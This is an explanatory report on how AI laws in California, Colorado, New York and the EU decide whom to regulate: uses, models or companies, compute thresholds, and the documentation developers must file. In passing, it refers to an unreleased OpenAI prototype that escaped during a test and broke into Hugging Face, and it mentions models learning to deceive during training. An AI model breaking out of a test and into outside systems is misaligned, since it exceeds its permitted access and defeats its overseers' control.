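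These objections imply opposite faults in the bill, which covered too few models if small ones can be as dangerous as large ones, and too many if danger depends on the setting. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, argued against relying on settings, arguing that once a dangerous system exists, nobody can enforce restrictions on what people do with it. Wiener told KQED, a Californian broadcaster, that people were already trying to shut down electricity grids and build chemical weapons, and that the question was whether large models should make this easier.

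Newsom left open the possibility of regulating models. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that safety protocols "must be adopted", and that a state law might be justified if it rested on evidence. He asked a group of experts, including Li, to help work out new guardrails. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, which requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) describes the law as putting guardrails on "the development of frontier artificial intelligence models". Like SB 1047, it does not depend on whether a model is used in a high-risk setting. Newsom had evidently come to accept duties on developers, as long as they were mainly duties of transparency.

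### Which rules burden more companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan think use-based regulation can be much more burdensome than regulating models, although its supporters often present it as the lighter option. Almost everyone uses frontier models, but only a few companies train them (five to ten in the United States, by Ball and Ramakrishnan's count). Their main example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that was under serious consideration until mid-March 2025. Legislators had proposed the same basic framework in at least a dozen states.

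HB 1709 would have required developers, distributors and corporate users of AI, except small businesses, to write a risk management plan and an "algorithmic impact assessment" whenever an AI system made a decision that could materially affect a consumer's access to a job, a loan, insurance, healthcare or education. Ball and Ramakrishnan objected to the bill's definition of a decision, which included small choices made on the way to a final one. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have to assess the algorithm that decided who saw the ad. An employer that used a chatbot to draft the job description might also have to write an assessment.

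This is a hostile reading of a bill that never became law, and a court might well have rejected that reading. Ball and Ramakrishnan also make the employer in their social media example a small business, even though they mention the bill's exemption for small businesses. But their point about the number of assessments does not depend on that example. If 500 employers use the recruitment tool built on Larkfield's model, a rule for models would require one assessment from the developer, while a rule like HB 1709 could require hundreds. Some employers would find it easier to do without the tool. Others would let only senior managers decide where to use AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to slow AI's spread, because companies tend to find good uses for a new technology by letting many people experiment with it.

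Colorado passed a law of this kind in 2024. Its AI Act covered high-risk systems and would have required many organisations using them to set up risk management, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations" (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026), and attempts to amend it failed in 2025. The developer xAI challenged the act in court in April 2026, and a federal judge temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). On 14 May, before the act had taken effect, Polis signed a replacement.

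The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare or essential public services. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper notes in *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The remaining requirements are mostly notice, record-keeping and a right to human review.

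Suppose an employer in Denver rejects a woman whom the recruitment tool ranked low. The employer must have told applicants that it uses such a tool. Within 30 days of the decision, it must explain in plain language what part the tool played and how she can find out more. She can correct false personal data and, where commercially reasonable, ask a person to reconsider. The recruitment firm must have given the employer a description of the tool's intended uses, its known limitations and the categories of data behind it.

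Colorado's law protects Larkfield's secrets by requiring very little of what Larkfield knows. The company probably has no obligations under the law, which exempts a company whose component ends up in such a tool without its actual knowledge. It also exempts general chatbots that nobody markets for these decisions, provided that their terms forbid such use. Much of the relevant training data is Larkfield's, but the recruitment firm has to describe that data only "to the extent known", and it may know little. The law also lets developers keep trade secrets out of their documentation and specifies that human reviewers need no access to source code or weights.

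The law does reach many other organisations. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) noted on 20 November 2026 that it applies to nonprofits and companies of any size. At that time, it was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) had reported in October that enforcement was suspended because of xAI's lawsuit. The state's attorney general was still working on the detailed rules. Until 2030, he must give companies 60 days to correct a violation, if correction is possible, before taking them to court.

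The total cost of complying is unclear. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that the state had published no quantitative estimate. It asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. EPIC, a privacy group, and two consumer organisations asked for stronger rules. Colorado is good evidence that use-based laws bind more organisations than model-based ones, but not yet evidence about the total burden, because posting a notice costs far less than running a programme of dangerous-capability tests.

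### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose mainly regulating large developers, with a smaller role for rules on models and uses. Both say their views are tentative. Ball joined the White House's science office after co-writing the proposal.

They reject use-based rules for frontier risks because those risks arise before a model is put to use. During training, a model may learn to deceive people, and the recruitment firm can neither detect nor remove that tendency. Use-based rules would also require legislators to foresee what people will do with models that may open up entirely new kinds of work.

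Their case against model-based rules begins with the trigger, the test that decides which models a law covers. In September 2024, the month SB 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at programming and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's compute threshold. Training compute is also hard to define and measure. A law could instead cover any model with a dangerous property, such as a tendency to deceive, but a developer could avoid the law by not looking for such properties.

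Models are also hard to count. Suppose Larkfield retrains its model slightly in March, connects it to new tools in April and combines it with a second model in May. If Larkfield must report each new model, somebody has to decide which of these changes created one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have Larkfield report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in whatever it is training, storing or running. Between those reports, it would also report major decisions likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. This is an improvement, but somebody must still decide which gains are large.

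Their best argument concerns risks that are not properties of any model. Applied to Larkfield, their examples look like this:

- A foreign government steals a training method that Larkfield guarded badly and builds a powerful model of its own.
- Larkfield hires an engineer without proper checks, and the engineer sabotages its safety systems.
- Managers quietly abolish the internal committee that was supposed to prevent such failures.
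- Larkfield runs hundreds of small models together, none of them large enough to meet a legal threshold.
- It has a highly capable agent that knows nothing dangerous about biology and a weaker model that does, and someone combines the two.

A test of Larkfield's main model would find none of these. OpenAI's failures before the Hugging Face breach belong on the list as well.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with medicines to explain why the company matters. American law regulates drugs mostly one product at a time. Developing a drug is slow, and little the manufacturer does after the pills leave the factory can make them more dangerous. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its internal processes can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight. They think frontier AI is more like banking, because hundreds of millions of people may depend on a system that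 its developer keeps changing and attackers keep trying to break into.

The comparison fits a model that stays on Larkfield's servers. If Larkfield releases the weights, it can no longer change or monitor the copies, and the model is then more like the pills. Company-based rules could still govern the decision to release, but they would have little effect afterward, so they do not resolve the dispute between Howard and Bengio.

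In their sample wording, the $1 billion trigger counts what a company spent on certain AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to spend in the current one. The research must aim, expressly or foreseeably, at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks and reason about as well as a typical person. Lawmakers could choose another amount or count only spending on compute. They could also combine the approaches, for instance by covering the whole company if one of its models exceeds 10^26 operations. SB 53 partly follows this approach, since it applies to large developers and, as the United States Studies Centre notes, takes their revenue into account.

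A spending trigger addresses Perault's complaint about start-ups better than SB 1047 did, because no small company spends $1 billion a year on research. It should also need fewer updates than a technical trigger, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. But a company could try to avoid it by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, for example through banking law's tests of common control, and that the division would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. They say less about the risk that companies will underreport their research spending. A company that buys chips for research, customer service and advertising has to decide how much of the bill counts as frontier research, and it has an incentive to choose a low figure.

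Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that a model can be dangerous even if its developer spends little, applies at least as strongly to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. A company could train a capable model on the outputs of a stronger one, or start from weights that someone else released, and spend far less than $1 billion. They accept that dangerous abilities may spread to many developers behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer if this happens. Strict controls on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. Ball and Ramakrishnan would fund protection for critical infrastructure, and they argue that the leading companies would still need their own rules because the newest risks are likely to appear at those companies first.

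Changing the target also doesn't settle how much a company must disclose. The proposal could mean anything from periodic reports to the constant inspections and operating licences required of nuclear power stations. It could also require companies to disclose new kinds of information, such as how Larkfield checks its staff and guards its training methods. That information would help a regulator judge Larkfield's security but could also help a thief get around it.

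The table applies the three approaches to Larkfield, assuming that its model is above the compute threshold and its research budget above $1 billion.

| Rule attaches to | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | The recruitment firm's careless instruction about gaps in a CV; an employer that gives a rejected applicant no explanation | Dangerous abilities that no product advertises; accidents during Larkfield's own tests |
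| Models | A tendency to invent facts that all three products share; help with chemical weapons | The careless instruction; groups of small models below the threshold; theft of a training method |
| Companies | Poor security; risky use of unreleased models inside Larkfield; dangerous combinations of models | The careless instruction; an equally capable model from a rival that spends less than $1 billion |

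## How a law decides which models it covers

Under the AI laws of the EU, California and New York, Larkfield's duties as a model developer depend first on how much compute it uses to train a model. A developer can estimate this before training starts, from plans it has to make anyway. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how the Commission applies the AI Act's tests. The Commission called compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but thought it impossible to list every ability that makes a model general-purpose. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who oppose compute thresholds, agree that nobody has yet found a better property of models to use.

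### Estimating training compute

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in training, the chips perform about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the weights. This gives the usual estimate for language models:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (roughly, the weights) and D is the number of tokens. If Larkfield's model has 400 billion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens, then C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25, but about a third of the 10^26 threshold in California and New York. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is about this size, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

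Larkfield could also estimate its training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 20,000 of them would need about six weeks to train Larkfield's model. The European Commission accepts either method, as long as the developer believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 operations may therefore have used 1.1 × 10^25 and exceeded the threshold.

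The compute used to train a model depends on the amount of training data as well as the model's size. Among the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, while one with 600 million took 1.3 × 10^23 because its developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens.

The American threshold comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the order set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 10^26 threshold remained in state legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research has shown that models become dangerous at 10^26. Supporters of SB 1047 chose that figure to cover the generation of models after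 GPT-4.

### The EU's tests

The European Commission first decides whether a model is general-purpose, which it normally is if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The draft guidelines had proposed 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final versions. The Commission raised the threshold after deciding that the smaller models among its examples were academic and nonprofit research projects, which it did not think the rules should cover. The test is indicative, so a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and a model below 10^23 can be if it has an unusually wide range of abilities.

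The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, which makes it a systemic-risk model. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. Because developers reserve chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate their training compute before pre-training begins. Larkfield would therefore have to report its 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP long before it had a model to sell. If its first estimate had been below the threshold, it would have had to keep counting, since later training adds to the total.

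Larkfield may contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. It could submit test scores, or forecasts of them, to show that its model is well behind the most advanced models. This argument should get easier over time, because the Commission treats "most advanced" as a moving standard rather than a fixed level of ability. Larkfield could not argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, not as proof that there is none. It would have to meet all the duties of a systemic-risk developer while it waited for an answer.

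The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. The criteria include the model's size, its training data, its test results, the tools it can use and how many users it has. If its model were designated, Larkfield could ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. Designation makes the EU's threshold less rigid than the American one, which leaves out any model trained with less than 10^26 operations, however capable it is. But somebody has to notice the model first, and the developer of a model below the threshold has no duty to report its compute.

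### The revenue test in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act combine the threshold of 10^26 operations with a test of company size. The heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue is easier to check than the $1 billion in research spending that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested, because companies already calculate it for their accounts. But a start-up that has raised billions from investors and has no product to sell could train a very powerful model and still avoid the heaviest duties.

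Californian legislators had tried other additions in SB 1047. The version of May 2024 also covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained on 10^26 operations. The final version replaced this with the $100 million minimum cost. The Institute for Law & AI explains that the first addition was meant to cover efficient models trained with less compute than the threshold, and the second to exclude models that became cheap to train as computing prices fell. A revenue test also excludes cheap models made by small companies, but it does not cover efficient models below the threshold.

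### Who answers for a modified model

Ball and Ramakrishnan asked how a regulator should count models when a developer keeps changing them. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a developer trains its model further, the result still counts as the same model, and the added compute counts toward that model's total.

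Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for the result if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Larkfield's model, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the recruitment firm fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on 100 million tokens of CVs and hiring decisions. By the same formula, this takes 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. A company that exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic-risk models, but its documentation only has to cover what it changed.

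If the company modifying the model does not know Larkfield's figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses the legal threshold of 10^25 instead. A third of that is about 3.3 × 10^24, so the company would become responsible after little more than a quarter of the work. Larkfield's secrecy would shift some legal risk to its customers.

The Commission accepts that few modifications currently use this much compute, but modifications that matter for safety can use far less. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews research on techniques for improving finished models, such as fine-tuning or connecting them to tools. Most of these techniques raised test scores more than training with five times the compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore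 be improved to perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, with almost no increase in its official compute count. Fine-tuning can also cheaply remove a model's safeguards, sometimes by accident.

A much lower threshold could cover too many models and developers. Williams and colleagues note that Hugging Face hosts more than 900,000 models, many of which seem to be modified versions of others, and that their makers range from hobbyists to multinationals. They expect lawmakers will have to make the original developers guard against dangerous modifications, for example by restricting what customers can change. Such a requirement would do little once a developer has released the model's weights.

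A company that distils a stronger model is responsible for the resulting model, but the EU's count of the new model's compute leaves out the training of the stronger one. Suppose a company uses a rival's 400-billion-parameter model to write 2 trillion tokens of examples. This takes two operations per weight for each token, or 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in total. The company then trains a 20-billion-parameter model on those examples and 8 trillion other tokens, which takes another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The new model's total is 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold, even though much of its ability comes from a model that took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

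The guidelines are less clear about a small version that Larkfield distils from its own model. If all later development counts as part of the original model's lifecycle, the small version is still a systemic-risk model. But the counting rules exclude the training of a "parent" model when the same company made the parent, which suggests that the small version is counted separately.

### What the count misses

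The table shows how the European Commission treats the main ways of making AI more capable.

| Source of ability | Counted | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Computation that adjusts the model's weights | Training the separate models that score its answers |
| Longer computation at the time of use | Nothing | All of it |
| Synthetic data (examples that a model wrote) | Producing private data, including discarded examples | Producing data that is publicly accessible |
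| Learning from a larger model | The small model's training, and producing private examples for it | Training the larger model |
| Several models | All training of models whose weights the developer merges into one | Other models that run alongside it |

A test can count the compute used for reinforcement learning without measuring how much that training improves a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that post-training used to take about 1% of a model's training compute and that by 2025 observers put its share at 10% to 20%. Many in the industry expected the newer reinforcement learning methods to need much less compute than pre-training for a given gain in ability. If so, a test that treats all operations alike will underrate the models that rely most on these methods.

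Computation at the time of use is a bigger gap, because a model with the same weights solves harder problems when it has longer to work on them. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that the Act's phrase about compute used for training could be read to cover computation during use. He also expects the 10^25 threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, since it is the only definite cutoff available to officials with limited staff. The Commission could designate a model that performs well when it has more time, but it would first need to test the model with that extra time.

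Under the rule on synthetic data, if Larkfield has a model write 100 answers and trains on only the best 10, all 100 count toward its total. Larkfield could exclude them by publishing them, but that would also give them to its rivals.

The guidelines also don't count compute used for research that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as experiments that lead to a more efficient training method. Ball and Ramakrishnan had asked what should happen if an AI model above the threshold discovers the better method and the developer uses it to train a new model below the threshold. The exclusion does not clearly apply, because no human learnt the lesson. But counting all of the first model's compute toward the second would also be odd. This question will matter more as developers hand more of their research to AI.

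OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics. According to Epoch AI, its training compute was probably below even the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Its successor, o3-mini, was probably below the threshold too, and it matched the full-size o1 in both fields only months after o1 came out.

### How current models compare

The largest models passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP long ago. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it estimated at or above that level, starting with GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first in its data above the American threshold of 10^26. It used about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 46 times the EU's threshold and more than four times the American one. Epoch AI projected around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027. The leading models of late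 2026 are therefore almost certainly above the EU's threshold, and most are probably above the American one as well.

The EU's threshold now covers many models that are no longer near the frontier. France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, also favoured revising the EU threshold. The trade association CCIA Europe complained to Euronews (2025) that the EU's proposed amendments to the AI Act did not raise the "outdated" figure.

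The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. An internal note made reviewing it a priority for 2026 but postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission had still not committed to a new figure, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The main changes that came into force in July concerned other parts of the Act, as summarised in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Raising the threshold to 10^26 would release Larkfield and let officials concentrate on the leaders. But the Commission would then depend more on designation to catch small, capable models, so postponing work on the other criteria looks unwise.

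### Models that stay inside the company

On a plain reading, the AI Act does not cover the unreleased prototype that broke into Hugging Face. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before release.

*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies cannot rely on this, because the Act may also apply to models they never release. The European Commission's guidelines give this view some support. They treat a model as on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

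Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, makes an exception for purely internal use. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, says this exception does not cover systemic-risk models. This does not necessarily mean that any internal use of such a model counts as placing it on the market, because the recital is about models that developers build into their own systems and then sell or put into service, and a recital cannot override an article. The Commission's guidelines are not binding either, so only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

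If Larkfield used an unreleased model to write and repair the code of the coding agent it sells in Europe, the Commission could plausibly call that use essential to a product. The research exemption would probably protect Larkfield if it only ran the model in security tests, but would be harder to claim if it used the same model for both purposes. OpenAI was running a test when its prototype escaped, so the argument that the law would cover that prototype is weak, even though the incident shows why coverage might be useful.

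### A secret needed to apply the test

Outsiders cannot reliably work out a model's training compute. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's test scores. When checked against models whose compute is known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below the threshold. Epoch AI also listed 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out being above it.

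A regulator therefore needs the number from the developer. A notification to the European Commission must give it to two significant figures and describe how the developer arrived at it. Anyone who also knew that Larkfield's model had 400 billion parameters could divide 3.6 × 10^25 by 6 × 400 billion and find that Larkfield had trained it on 15 trillion tokens. If Larkfield calculated the number from its hardware instead, its description could reveal how many chips it has and how efficiently it runs them.

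If Larkfield contested the classification, it would also have to provide its actual or expected test results. The Commission strongly advises developers to include the model's architecture, its number of parameters, how they selected and processed the data, and their training techniques. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets. The public could therefore learn that Larkfield's model is on the list without learning how much compute was used to train it.

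## What developers must put in writing in the European Union and China

Larkfield's notification to the European Commission is only the first document it owes under EU law. Article 53 of the AI Act requires every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to do four things:

- write technical documentation of the model, keep it up to date and give it to the authorities on request;
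- give information to companies that want to build the model into their own applications;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to recognise and respect rightsholders' refusals to let others mine their works for data;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Article 55 also requires developers of systemic-risk models to test those models for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers can handle most of this paperwork by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide that independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025.

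### The technical documentation

The AI Act's *Annex XI* lists what developers must document for the authorities. The first item is a general description of the model: its intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats and licence. Developers must then explain how they trained the model, why they made the main design choices and what they designed the model to optimise for. They must also describe the type, origin and amount of the data they used, how they selected and cleaned it, and any checks for unsuitable sources or bias. Finally, they must report training compute, training time and energy consumption.

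Article 53 requires every developer's documentation to include the results of the model's evaluation. But Annex XI lists those results only among the extra items for systemic-risk models, and the Code's standard form has no field for them. A developer below the systemic-risk threshold could therefore complete the form without reporting any test results.

Downstream companies get a shorter document. The AI Act's Annex XII is mostly about fitting the model into a product, for example how it interacts with other software and how much text it can take in at once. It also covers the architecture, the number of parameters, and the type, origin and curation of the training data. It leaves out training compute, energy use and the reasons for design choices.

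The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, must request technical documentation before seeing it. Under the Code of Practice's *Transparency Chapter*, each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. National authorities, which mainly supervise applications, must go through the AI Office. Larkfield could therefore complete its documentation and never be asked to show it, though it must keep old versions until ten years after the model's release. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

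### Who sees what

The Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form* combines both annexes in one document and marks who may receive each item. The table lists the form's main items, along with the public summary of training content and the extra test documentation for systemic-risk models.

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | General description | General description | General description | No |
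| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | Range | Range | No |
| Training methods and reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Types of data source | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with some names |
| How the developer obtained and selected data | Yes | Yes | No | In part |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No | One of three broad ranges |
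| Languages, regions and subjects in the data | Yes | Yes | No | In general terms |
| Checks for bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No | No |
| Training time | Days, and days per type of chip | Range | No | No |
| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | No | Yes | No |
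| Tests of a systemic-risk model | Yes | Yes | No | Summary, if needed to manage risks |

The form protects developers more than the Act does. Annex XII entitles downstream companies to "the architecture and number of parameters", but the form gives them only a range for the parameter count, such as 100 billion to 500 billion.

The recruitment firm also won't receive the description of regions and languages or the account of checks for bias, which the form sends only to the authorities. The firm could use both, because its tool is high-risk and it must consider whether the training data suits the people the tool will rank. It can ask Larkfield for more. A developer that has signed the Code must supply what a downstream company needs to understand the model and meet that company's legal duties, normally within 14 days, but the developer may still protect its trade secrets. This improves on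 the 2021 draft, which gave Larkfield no reason to help, though how much depends on how Larkfield answers.

### Larkfield fills in the form

Some of Larkfield's entries might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the AI Office | Entry for the recruitment firm |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer | Transformer |
| Parameters | 4.0 × 10^11 | 100 billion to 500 billion |
| Training data | 1.5 × 10^13 tokens | None |
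| Training compute | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | None |
| Training time | 4 × 10^1 days; 8 × 10^5 H100 days | None |
| Selection of data | A small model, trained on pages that teachers have rated, scores every web page. Larkfield keeps the top 12% and repeats the best mathematics pages four times. | None |
| Curation | Larkfield removes duplicates, advertisements and low-quality pages. | The same |

A rival would learn nothing from the entries for architecture and curation, because nearly every developer could write the same. The model's size and the amount of data are more interesting, but knowing them does not help anyone train a better model.

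A rival could use the reported training time to work out how many chips Larkfield used and how efficiently they ran. An H100 day is one Nvidia H100 chip running for one day. Dividing 8 × 10^5 H100 days by 4 × 10^1 days shows that Larkfield used about 20,000 chips. At top speed, 8 × 10^5 H100 days would yield about 6.8 × 10^25 operations. Larkfield reports 3.6 × 10^25, so its chips ran at about 53% of their top speed. The true figure is 50%, and the difference comes from rounding. A rival whose own chips run at 35% would learn that it could do much better, but it wouldn't learn how.

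The entry on data selection would help a rival most. It describes a method that Larkfield may have found only after months of experiments, and another company could try it within weeks. But Larkfield can most easily be vague in the fields whose disclosure would hurt it most. The form recommends 300 words for data selection and does not say how specific they should be, so "a trained classifier filters web pages by quality" might be enough until the AI Office asks for details.

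### The public summary of training content

The training data summary is the only one of these documents that every developer must publish. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says the summary should help people exercise their legal rights, especially copyright holders and people whose personal data a developer has collected. The template has three parts. The first identifies the model and gives the rough size and general character of its training data, the second lists the data sources, and the third describes how the developer respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

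How much a developer must reveal about a source depends on how secret that source is:

- **Public datasets.** The developer must name and link to every large one. "Large" means more than 3% of all the public datasets it used for that type of content, such as text or images. It can describe smaller ones in general terms.
- **Data licensed from rightsholders.** The developer only has to say that such licences exist and whether they cover text, images, audio or video. The Commission reasons that the rightsholders already know, because they signed the contracts.
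- **Other private datasets.** The developer names the main ones if their use is publicly known, and otherwise describes their content.
- **Websites it scraped itself.** The developer must describe the content, name its crawlers (the programs that collect pages) and list the most important internet domains.
- **User data.** It must say whether it trained on users' conversations with its model or on data from its other services, and describe those services.
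- **Synthetic data.** It must name any general-purpose model on the market that produced training examples. If it used an unreleased model, it has to give some information about that model.

No developer has to publish its exact mixture of sources, which is probably the most valuable secret in the list. The only figure it must give for text is one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. Larkfield would tick the last. The recruitment firm could combine this with the range it has for the model's size. Training a model with at least 100 billion parameters on at least 10 trillion tokens takes at least 6 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming that the model uses all its parameters for every token. That minimum is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so the firm could not tell from the two ranges which legal class the model is in.

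The rule on domains requires developers to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took from each. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If Larkfield scraped 30 million domains, it would have to publish the names of 3 million, while a start-up that scraped the same domains would have to publish only 1,000.

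Larkfield's list would probably include a newspaper with a large archive but not an illustrator with forty drawings on a personal website. She could ask Larkfield whether it had used her site. The Commission recommends that developers answer such questions, but they don't have to. Even the owner of a listed domain can't tell from the list which pages Larkfield used.

The rule also has a large gap, because it covers only websites that the developer scraped itself or had someone scrape for it. If Larkfield took its pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, the archive would count as a public dataset. Larkfield would have to name it and explain in general how it chose the parts it used, but would not have to list any domains. The illustrator could look herself up in the archive, but could not find out whether Larkfield had filtered out her drawings.

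The European Commission promises rightsholders "detailed descriptions of both public and private datasets" in its *General FAQ*. This overstates what the template requires, since a developer can account for all its licensed data by ticking a few boxes.

The domain list could also help an attacker choose where to plant malicious text. The advantage is modest, because the list has millions of names and doesn't show how much Larkfield took from each. A start-up's list of 1,000 would be more useful. Some companies may be more uncomfortable naming the source of their synthetic data, since a company that trained a model on a rival's outputs would have to name the rival's model in public if it filled in the template honestly.

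The AI Office can check whether a developer has completed the template properly, but does not check whether the developer used a particular book or song. The maximum fine for an inadequate summary is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers must publish the summary by the time they release the model. If they train the model further, they must update the summary, normally every six months. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish one.

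### Who has published a summary

Very few developers published a summary of their training content in the first months of the duty, when the AI Office could not yet fine anyone. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched in January 2026, five months after the duty began, and found four summaries, plus a Microsoft document that resembled the template without claiming to follow it. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had instead published brief descriptions of their data, as they had for earlier models.

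Blankvoort and colleagues graded the five documents by breaking the template down into 242 questions and giving important ones more weight. One person scored each document and a second checked the scores. The summary for Apertus, a family of open Swiss models, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model got 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered the question of whether it had used public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

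These grades measure how well a company filled in the template, and a good grade doesn't always mean the public learned much. Bria AI, which makes image generators, scored 87% and 95%. It had trained its model only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data.

The big developers began publishing summaries as the start of enforcement on 2 August 2026 approached. A later count by Maynard, who collects the summaries in a dataset, found them for 11 models from seven organisations, now including Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic, Mistral and xAI were still missing. By the time enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported summaries from Anthropic and Mistral too. The lab, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, had assessed nearly eight times as many documents as in January. Part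 of the increase must come from new models, but the timing suggests that the threat of fines mattered more than the duty itself.

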